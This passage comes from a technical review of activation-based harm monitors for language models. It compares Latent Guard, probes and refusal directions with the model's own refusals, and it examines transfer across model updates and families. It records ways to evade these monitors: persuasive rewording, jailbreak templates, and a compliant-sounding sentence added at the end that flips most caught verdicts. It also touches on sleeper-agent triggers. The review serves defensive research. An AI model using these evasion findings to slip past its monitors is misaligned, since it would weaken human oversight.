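| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless, refused by the model | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

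Every jailbreak prompt in the test of Latent Guard was harmful, so a detector that simply flagged every jailbreak template would score 100%. Harmless prompts in the same templates would have revealed this flaw, but the test contained none. The results therefore give weaker support than they appear to for using Latent Guard as a veto that can cut off the model's response, which is how the conference slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* present it.

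The harmfulness score also barely changed after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, even though the models then answered new harmful requests. But the refusal representation was similarly stable, so this result doesn't show that the harmfulness score is independent of refusal.

### Using disagreement between models

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested these claims on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. It compared 38 readouts, from 19 combinations of method and training data, each applied at both token positions. The methods included Latent Guard, logistic probes, small neural networks and refusal directions.

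They treat a detector's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

They call a score faithful if the judgment dominates. They can't measure a and b directly, because the model's plan and judgment depend on many of the same features of the request. Instead, they use prompts that one model refuses and another answers. On these prompts, a score should differ between the models if it follows each model's own plan, but not if it is based only on the request.

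Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts on which they disagree. Let π_AB be the chance that A's score is higher for a random prompt that only A refused than for a random prompt that only B refused. Let π_BA be the chance that B's score is higher for the prompt that only B refused. The disagreement statistic is:

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose the two models agree on the score s(x) of every prompt x. For a prompt x that only A refused and a prompt y that only B refused, π_AB is the chance that s(x) > s(y), and π_BA is the chance that s(y) > s(x). If ties count as half, these add up to 1, so Π is 0, however well the shared score predicts refusals. Π is positive when each model's score follows that model's own refusals.

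The example below has four prompts.

| Prompt | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | A only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | B only | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | B only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the shared score, the prompt refused by A scores higher in three of the four pairs, so π_AB = 0.75, π_BA = 0.25 and Π = 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. With separate scores, the prompt refused by A ranks higher on A's score in all four pairs, and the prompt refused by B ranks higher on B's score in three, so Π = 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75.

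For comparison, Mishra and colleagues computed Π for the probability that the model's first word would open a refusal, about as direct a measure of the plan as possible. Π was 0.45 and 0.49 on their two test sets. It fell short of 1 partly because they labelled refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, an error-prone method. They left two models out of this statistic because most of those models' labels on the disputed prompts were wrong.

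A Π of zero does not prove that a score reflects a judgment. If all the models planned to refuse the same prompts for the same reasons, a score based on that plan would also give zero. Each pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans were not identical.

On 1,048 prompts with varied refusal behaviour, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. Mishra and colleagues therefore confirmed the original study's finding that the two positions carry different signals, and did so in many more models.

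The original study also found that models refused fewer harmful requests without the template tokens, and took this as a sign that the tokens help form the refusal. Mishra and colleagues did not confirm that interpretation. When they repeated the test on 18 models, most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies. In Llama-3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those replies that actually complied fell from 88% to 10%.

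### A judgment close to the wording

To test detection, Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 requests that someone had rewritten so that their surface pointed to the wrong class.

| Change | Class | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, dialect, misspellings, technical terms or question form | Harmful | 662 |
| A persuasive argument that makes the request sound legitimate | Harmful | 750 |
| Jailbreak tactics | Harmful | 300 |
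| The same kind of jailbreak tactics | Harmless | 300 |
| One or two words changed to sound violent or criminal | Harmless | 236 |

At the last instruction token, the original Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the text, reached 0.75 and outperformed Latent Guard on every model. The text classifier had 2,000 training examples per class and Latent Guard had 100, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

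Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's AUROC in all 15 models, by 0.10 to 0.37. Latent Guard also failed on the harmless jailbreak prompts that the original study had left out. In Gemma-3 12B, it missed only 11% of the harmful jailbreak prompts but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. Across the models, these two error rates added up to between 78% and 96%, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3 and 100% for random guessing.

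Optimised probes performed better on the same activations. With 2,000 examples per class, a logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.809. Classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise a text, scored similarly (0.794 and 0.811). The probe's one clear advantage was on persuasively framed requests, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a comparable embedding classifier. Mishra and colleagues conclude that readouts at this position mostly reflect a judgment of the request, which a classifier can usually learn from the text alone.

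### A copy of the model's decision

The next comparison treats the model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted how many harmful prompts each detector flagged. The figures below are medians on the reworded prompts. Π is zero by definition for detectors that use only the text.

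| Detector | Training examples per class | Π | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 100 | 0.05 | 22.5% |
| Logistic probe, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.09 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 100 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Refusal direction, last template token | 100 | 0.44 | 44.5% |
| Probability of a refusal opening | None | 0.49 | 31.4% |
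| TF-IDF classifier | 2,000 | 0 | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Separately trained | 0 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token nearly doubled its detection rate. It clearly beat the model's refusal in 12 of the 15 models and was clearly worse in none. The median gain across individual models was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the table suggests.

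This detector probably measures the model's decision more finely than a yes-or-no refusal label can. Its high Π suggests this, and a refusal direction built in the style of Arditi and colleagues caught almost exactly as many harmful prompts. Training on more examples of harm also made probes at this position worse, though it should have helped if the activations mainly carried a judgment of harm. With 100 examples per class, the logistic probe caught a median of 8.2 points more than the refusal label. With 2,000, it caught 2.5 points less, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

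The extra detections also look more like near-refusals than hidden objections. Any gain over the refusal has to come from harmful prompts that the model supposedly answered. At the median, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those that it answered. The change relative to the refusal is therefore about:

−0.32 × 0.06 + 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ +0.10

But many of these "answers" did not actually comply. In an audit of 135 such replies from three models, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that contained none of the listed phrases. For example, when asked for statistics about blondes being less intelligent, Qwen3 8B replied that there was no credible evidence for this. The audit did not select the replies that Latent Guard had flagged, but Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 flagged replies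 and found that three or four complied outright, so the detector does catch some real failures.

The pattern held across all 38 readouts. Those with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the refusal by a median of 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No readout had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. When Mishra and colleagues read Latent Guard one layer at a time at the last template token, the link to the decision and the gain in detection both appeared around 40% to 50% of the way through the model. No layer at either position was both independent of the decision and better than the refusal.

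### The exception: alarming but harmless requests

One of the reworded prompts asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged it at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3 12B refused it, and on that model Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token, where the readout matched the model's mistaken refusal.

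With enough data, some independent readouts could avoid both errors. Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds using only the alarming but harmless prompts. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught 47 to 57 points more harmful prompts than the refusal did. A text-embedding classifier trained on the same examples gained only 3.4 points, so the probes were using information in the activations that the classifier had not learned. That information was mostly independent of the model's decision, since the probes had a Π of about 0.1.

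This advantage is limited because the harmless training examples included many requests of the same kind, taken from benchmarks that test for excessive refusal. The thresholds also caused false alarms elsewhere. At the last instruction token, the logistic probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak prompts, while the models refused about 4% of them. One flagged prompt was an ordinary question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, presented as part of a fictitious system upgrade.

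The study has other limits. Mishra and colleagues did not test token positions between the two they chose, or probes that combine several positions, so they could have missed a judgment spread across tokens. They set each model's threshold using about 24 flagged harmless prompts, and language models wrote and checked the alarming prompts with almost no human review. The researchers also say better labels for the replies could change their conclusion. That conclusion would be weaker, for instance, if most answers that the later readouts flag turned out to be full compliance.

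### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of reliance on wording. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that fit a boundary between two classes, on last-token activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but caught between 0% and 43.4% of the requests in new harmful datasets.

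These results look much worse than the AUROCs above 0.94 for HarmBench in the previous section, but they measure detection at a fixed threshold, and the harmful training data was different. One of the two harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, contains questions, while the harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions. A classifier could have learned partly to tell questions from instructions, which would make it miss harmful requests written as instructions.

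To test this kind of explanation, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the prompts from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the classifiers had been responding largely to the phrasing.

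Individual words also affected the classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the same models were at least 96.5% accurate on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets. This suggests that the models had information the classifiers did not use, although Wang and colleagues did not report how well the models judged the edited prompts.

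These were trained classifiers, but averaging is unlikely to remove the problem, because a difference in means also picks up differences in phrasing. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, training a logistic probe on the original 200 examples gave almost the same direction as averaging each class (median cosine 0.999).

### Detectors that ignore the rule

A judgment of content should change when the standard changes. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days violates a 90-day limit but not a 500-day one. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors of rule violations respond to such changes.

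Their own detector, the Internal Compliance Score (ICS), uses a difference in means. They give a model a rule followed by a scenario and record the activation at the last token. The direction points from violations to compliant cases, so a higher score means the case looks more compliant. They choose the layer on one set of held-out cases and the threshold on another.

The main test used Llama-3.2-1B and OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 areas, including data protection, health privacy and platform policies. After Sadhu and colleagues deleted a field that stated the outcome of each case, ICS reached an average AUROC of 0.952. With only ten labelled pairs per area, it reached 0.939.

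The result is less impressive against suitable baselines. Random directions reached 0.714 when Sadhu and colleagues gave them the same search for the best layer. The best simple baseline in each area averaged 0.925, and in 14 of the 20 areas it was a direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones. ICS beat the best baseline in 11 areas, one fewer than the target Sadhu and colleagues had set before the test.

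They then changed or removed the rule and recomputed the direction each time.

| Text given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another rule from the same area | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different area | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

ICS did not need the rule. This may be due to the dataset, since a scenario that describes obvious misconduct reveals the label whatever the rule is. Sadhu and colleagues built a second test in which the label can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone. In one example, a rule allows a bank to use simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second rule swaps the two limits. One scenario involves a retail account and the other an institutional account, each with a balance of $2,500. Simplified checks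 on the retail account break the first rule but comply with the second, and the reverse is true for the institutional account.

On 200 such groups of four cases, ICS had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 in three models. The best probe trained directly on these cases reached only 0.670. An 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The 0.849 comes from a subsample of 40 groups with one prompt, but it shows that the task is solvable.

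Giving a detector the rule did not solve the problem either. Latent Policy Guard, a model designed to apply custom policies, cited the correct rule in 91% to 95% of cases. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the behaviour, only 7.1% of its verdicts changed from unsafe to safe.

ICS transferred well between areas of OmniCompliance, with an AUROC of 0.943 for directions taken from other areas. This would be expected if all the directions captured the same general impression of wrongdoing. Transfer to other kinds of data was much weaker. Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets on compliance and safety, left out each one in turn and computed a direction from the rest. The average AUROC on the left-out data was 0.728, the same as for a TF-IDF classifier, but the two methods differed widely on individual datasets. ICS did better on OmniCompliance (0.783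 against 0.523) and much worse on a set of legal questions (0.549 against 0.865).

AUROC fell to 0.552 when a direction built only from compliance data was tested on safety data, and to 0.476 when a direction built only from safety data was tested on compliance data. Thresholds transferred badly even where the direction worked. Using a threshold set on other datasets raised the false-alarm rate to between 77% and 94%.

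Sadhu and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.962 across nine models, including several fine-tuned versions. They computed a new direction in each model from ten labelled pairs, so they reused the method rather than the vector.

### Consequences for a veto

A veto based on wording is independent of the model's decision, but it offers little that a text classifier could not. It will tend to block harmless requests that sound dangerous, and users can get around it by rewording. Reading activations can also introduce new weaknesses. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case reversed the verdict on 72.4% of the violations that ICS had caught, compared with 3.4% for the TF-IDF classifier. ICS reads only the last token, so text near the end has a large effect on the score.

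A veto based on the model's plan can still be useful. It runs before the model writes its first word, takes almost no compute and catches some requests that would otherwise get a hedged or partly harmful answer. It can also warn an operator early that the model is likely to refuse. As with HiddenDetect, though, jailbreaks also weaken the signal, so the veto in effect relies on the same judgment as the model's own refusal.

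In one example, Gemma-3 12B explained how people fabricate invoices in response to a question presented as fraud prevention. Latent Guard did not flag the request at either position. Llama Guard 3 did not flag it either, so a separately trained classifier can miss the same kind of request. Each of the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed requests without any of these detectors flagging them.

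An independent judgment of content would make the best veto, since it could flag a request that the model was about to answer. None of the activation readouts in these studies provides one reliably. The readouts at the last instruction token were mostly independent, but they did not beat the model's own refusal on the full mix of reworded prompts. One external detector, a commercial model, beat both on the same prompts. It compares each prompt with a written definition of harm and returns a probability. However, it requires paying for an extra call on every prompt, and Mishra and colleagues could not inspect its training data.

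## Can a direction be copied unchanged into an updated model or an unrelated one?

Copying a direction means taking the dot product of the unchanged vector with the new model's activations. This often works between related models, where one started training from the other's weights or both started from the same weights. There is no reason to expect it to work between models trained separately.

Related models share a coordinate system because further training starts from existing weights. Each layer already reads and writes particular combinations of coordinates, and training adjusts these combinations. The source of the training text matters less. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, but its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it shares its coordinates with the Qwen model, not with DeepSeek-R1.

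Separately trained models start from different random weights, so they share no coordinate system even when their widths match. Two models can produce exactly the same text and still have incompatible coordinates. For example, if we renumbered the coordinates of a model's activations and rearranged its weights to match, its output would stay the same, but the entries of a direction computed before the change would multiply the wrong activations.

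### A yardstick for unrelated directions

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of cosines fall between −0.031 and 0.031. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above zero.

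This yardstick assumes that all directions are equally likely, but in real models a few coordinates have very large values and can dominate a cosine. In one model family studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), the raw cosine between two related models' directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model made the cosine much more stable, and the angles below use that scaling.

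### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos trained logistic probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

The probes separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Each test left out a group of safe and unsafe prompts that shared alarming words. In the table, "copied" is the AUROC of the base model's probe on the successor, and "native" is that of a probe trained on the successor. The angle is between the two models' difference-in-means directions.

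| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled, copied / native | Angle | Instruction-tuned, copied / native | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

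Copying a direction from a base model into its successor changed AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027 relative to the base model. The successors' native probes scored higher than the copied ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, because the successors were a little easier to read than the base models.

On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, copying changed AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053. The largest gap between a copied and a native probe was 0.06, in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B. The base probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840 on this harder data, so copying preserved fairly modest performance.

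Tsatsos also looked at models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were nearly identical to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so copying a probe into them hardly tested whether it would work in a changed model.

Other kinds of information can transfer less reliably. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes to predict what models would say on subjects they normally refuse to discuss. Probes trained on base models often worked about as well on the instruction-tuned versions as probes trained on those versions, but some did much worse, especially on questions about political figures and made-up names.

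All of these results come from trained probes and may not apply to class-mean directions, because the two methods weight coordinates differently and an update may disturb some coordinates more than others. But Tsatsos also copied a plain difference-in-means direction at every layer, and AUROC fell by at most 0.030, in the distilled Llama model. The earlier tests of mean directions copied into instruction-tuned models gave a similar result in three of four families. Class-mean directions can therefore keep most of their ranking accuracy when copied between related models. Tsatsos did not test whether a copied direction could steer the updated model.

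### How ranking survives a rotation

Even a 35° rotation may have little effect on the old direction's scores. Suppose the average harmless activation in a base model is (0, 0) and the average harmful one is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). After an update, only the harmful average moves, to (4, 2.3). The new difference in means points 30° away from the old one, but the old direction still gives average scores of 0 and 4 because its scores don't depend on the second coordinate. A native direction could use the extra separation along that coordinate, so a copied direction can keep its old accuracy and still be less accurate than a native one.

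Even when the rotation does reduce the separation, ranking falls slowly. Tsatsos derives a reference value by assuming that both classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal size. If θ is the angle between the old and new directions, the copied direction keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the classes. In terms of AUROC:

copied AUROC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(native AUROC))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a native AUROC of 0.93, the formula gives:

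| Angle | Cosine | Copied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 89.1° | 0.016 | 0.51 |

In the distilled models, the copied probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent advantage, and the pattern is tentative because there were only four families.

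The formula can also greatly underestimate how well a copied direction works. For the 73° rotation seen earlier in Gemma-3, it predicts an AUROC of 0.72, but the copied direction reached 0.922. Testing the direction on the new model is therefore more reliable than inferring its performance from the angle.

As controls, Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt started with "How". Most rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated more in every model family. A rotation of this size therefore doesn't mean that distillation targeted safety.

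### Updates that damage ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested smaller updates and found more damage. Duan trained logistic probes on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then applied 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes were tested on four monitoring tasks at six layers, and each test was repeated with probes trained on five different samples of data. This gave 2,520 tests, excluding cases where Gemma had no suitable public version.

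Some updates only quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information, using LoRA, a method that learns small additions to the weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

Quantisation caused a large drop in 1.9% of tests and never pushed AUROC below 0.70. LoRA caused a large drop in 43% of tests and pushed AUROC below 0.70 in 14%. Merging LoRA's additions into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights rather than from how the operator ran the model. Fine-tuning an already quantised model was worst, with large drops in 54% of tests.

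The results also depended on the task. The figures below combine all types of update.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
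| XSTest, unsafe against safe | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

Nearly all the large drops came from fine-tuning, so the rates for fine-tuned models alone are higher, at least 50% for harmful requests and 82% for personal information.

The XSTest labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses it. Duan calls the task "refusal-compliance" and concludes that retraining a behaviour can leave its monitor working, but the result is weak evidence about monitors for refusal itself. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic, so the results on them are also limited evidence about real use.

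These results appear to conflict with those of Tsatsos, since distillation is a far larger intervention than a small LoRA update. Task choice explains part of the difference, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, Duan's most stable task. Tsatsos also chose layers by validation, while Duan included early and late layers whether or not they were the best. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

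*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning does much more damage than quantisation. However, its standard probes for XSTest became clearly less accurate after fine-tuning on refusals, so a task that was stable in Duan's experiments may still be affected by updates.

### Thresholds that fail after an update

In the distillation study, the probes' rankings of prompts transferred to the distilled models better than their thresholds did. At the default threshold, a 50% estimated chance that a prompt is unsafe, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% in the distilled models.

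Changing the dataset but not the model caused a different failure. Tsatsos set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but at those thresholds the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, isolated the effect of a model update by scoring the same prompts before and after it. They tested 16 public model updates in 18 settings and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten settings and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any setting, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

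In ten of those 11 failures, the gate became too strict rather than too permissive, the opposite of the danger an operator might expect. False-alarm rates rose in eight of the first nine settings, compared with two of the other nine. Shire and Kim can't attribute this difference to the type of update because the two groups also used different prompt formats.

Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of the effect. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold flags 6.4%. AUROC won't change if the harmful scores shift and stretch in the same way. Predictions based on the mean and standard deviation were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change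 in the false-alarm rate in 57 of 63 tests.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that features from base models remained relevant after instruction tuning but became active in different contexts or with different strengths. A direction can therefore still track a property while its typical score changes.

### Repairing a copied detector

Duan found that the old information usually remained in the updated model. In 42 tests, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, realignment, needs no new labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations.

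Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not become stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Recovering half the lost AUROC counted as success, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical recovery was much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on fitting the map to both models' activations on the same prompts.

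Realignment can repair the ranking but leave the gate with the wrong threshold. In experiments by Shire and Kim, it preserved AUROC, but with a map fitted by ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. With a map limited to a rotation, the rate was off by that much in six of nine cases in the first group and four of nine in the second.

The simplest way to repair a threshold is to rescore the harmless prompts that originally set it, using the updated model, and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the first nine settings, this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels but can't measure how many harmful prompts the detector still catches.

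The stored prompts also help in deciding whether a repair is necessary. Across layers in the first group of updates, a check based on AUROC found only 1.9% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Estimating the new rate from scores on the stored harmless prompts found 91.8% of those cases and correctly ruled out 89.8% of the others.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using information available before the update. At best, checking the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk caught 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple lookup table did. This could help a team with many probes decide which to check first. But the predictions were only slightly better than the lookup table on a model left out of training, and the study included only two models.

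### Between models with the same parent

Copying a direction can also work between two models when neither comes from the other. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on harmful examples from different narrow areas, such as insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They asked each model 350 questions and had another model rate how harmful the answers were.

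Probes were trained on each of six models to separate harmful answers from harmless ones, using the average activation over the answer. Each model's probes were then tested on the other five. All 30 ordered pairs performed above chance, and transfer worked best in layers 32 to 48. The probes were applied to answers the models had already written, so the results don't show that a gate could reuse the probes on requests. All the models answered the same questions, so the probes may have partly learned which questions tend to draw harmful answers.

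Weckauff and colleagues also compared difference-in-means directions. Those for harmful answers had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 among the models trained on financial, medical and extreme-sports advice. The chance level in 5,120 dimensions is about 0.014, so these directions were clearly related.

The cosines did not predict transfer well, though. A second set of probes, which detected whether a model was describing itself as misaligned, transferred even better than the probes for harmful answers. Yet the corresponding mean directions had a cosine of only 0.13 between the models trained on financial advice and insecure code. The cosines were measured between class-mean directions, while the transfer results came from trained probes, so the mean directions themselves might have transferred less well.

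### Between unrelated models

There is little direct evidence on copying directions between unrelated models, partly because the models' widths often differ, which makes copying impossible. Tsatsos reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and detected the trigger using the difference between average activations on two contrasting prompts. Their directions generalised well between sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but shared a base model, but not across base models.

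The results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) can't count as evidence for or against transfer, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 stating that errors in the evaluation code meant the paper's empirical results were not supported. The paper had reported that probes trained on instruction-tuned models to detect harmful replies reached an AUROC of 0.717 on Mistral's base model and 0.700 on Llama's, compared with 0.942 and 1.000 on the instruction-tuned versions. It had also reported that cosines between the probes' weights in unrelated models (Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4) were all below 0.02 in absolute value.

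Even correctly measured near-zero cosines would be hard to interpret, because unmatched axes would produce them whether the two models represented harm similarly or completely differently. To tell which, researchers first have to translate between the two coordinate systems, for instance with a fitted map.

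## Can a fitted map carry a direction into another model family?

A fitted map can carry a direction between separately trained models, even when their activations have different widths. In the best evidence so far, a direction carried into another model family keeps most of its ability to rank inputs. Steering is less certain. Vectors carried between families can greatly change a model's behaviour, but in the study with the strictest controls, random vectors of the same length had at least half as much effect.

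Fitting a map from model A to model B works much like Duan's realignment of probes after a model update. Each text x, run through both models, gives a pair of activations, h_A(x) and h_B(x). Researchers then look for a matrix M and an offset b that turn the first into a good approximation of the second, usually by minimising

Σ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over all the texts. The last term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the entries of M small. It matters most when there are fewer texts than coordinates, because many matrices then fit the pairs perfectly.

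Fitting a map is a form of training. A map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has 2,304 × 3,584 entries, about 8.3 million, and fitting sets them by minimising a loss. A direction computed by averaging is therefore no longer training-free once a fitted map has carried it into another model. Methods based on shared anchor prompts try to avoid the fit. But the map can be fitted on ordinary text without labels, and one map can carry any number of directions.

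Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so researchers can easily pair their activations token by token. Models from different families may split the same word into different tokens. A simple solution is to pair only the activations at the end of each text, when both models have processed the same words.

### Reading and steering follow different rules

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives two rules for carrying a direction from model A to model B, and the right one depends on what the direction will be used for.

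A steering direction is a shift. If the activation in A moves from h_A to h_A + δ, its image in B moves by

(M_A→B (h_A + δ) + b) − (M_A→B h_A + b) = M_A→B δ

The offset cancels, so the steering vector in B is M_A→B δ.

A readout direction w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. In B there is no h_A to score, but a second map, fitted in the opposite direction, can estimate it from h_B. Substituting the estimate gives

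w·h_A ≈ w·(M_B→A h_B + b′) = (M_B→Aᵀ w)·h_B + w·b′

The readout direction in B is therefore M_B→Aᵀ w, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·b′ adds the same amount to every score, so a gate's threshold t in A corresponds to t − w·b′ in B. This threshold is approximate because the map is approximate.

As an example, suppose A has two coordinates, B has three, and the reverse map is

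M_B→A = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 2, 0]]

The first coordinate in A is the sum of the first and third coordinates in B, and the second coordinate in A is twice the second in B. For w = (1, 1), the readout rule gives (1, 2, 1). The pseudo-inverse of the matrix gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the smallest shift in B that maps to a shift of (1, 1) in A. The next table gives the scores of two activations under each vector.

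| Activation in B | Image in A | Score in A | Score with (1, 2, 1) | Score with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (5, 2) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| (1, 3, 1) | (2, 6) | 8 | 8 | 2.5 |

The vector (1, 2, 1) reproduces the scores exactly, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) ranks the two activations in the wrong order. For steering, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) works better because adding it in B moves the image in A by (1, 1), as intended. Adding (1, 2, 1) moves the image by (2, 4), twice as far in the second coordinate as in the first.

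Sadeghi and Becker fit the forward map separately instead of inverting the reverse one. Either way, if one direction both triggers the gate and steers the model in A, the operator generally needs two different vectors in B.

### How well the two rules work across families

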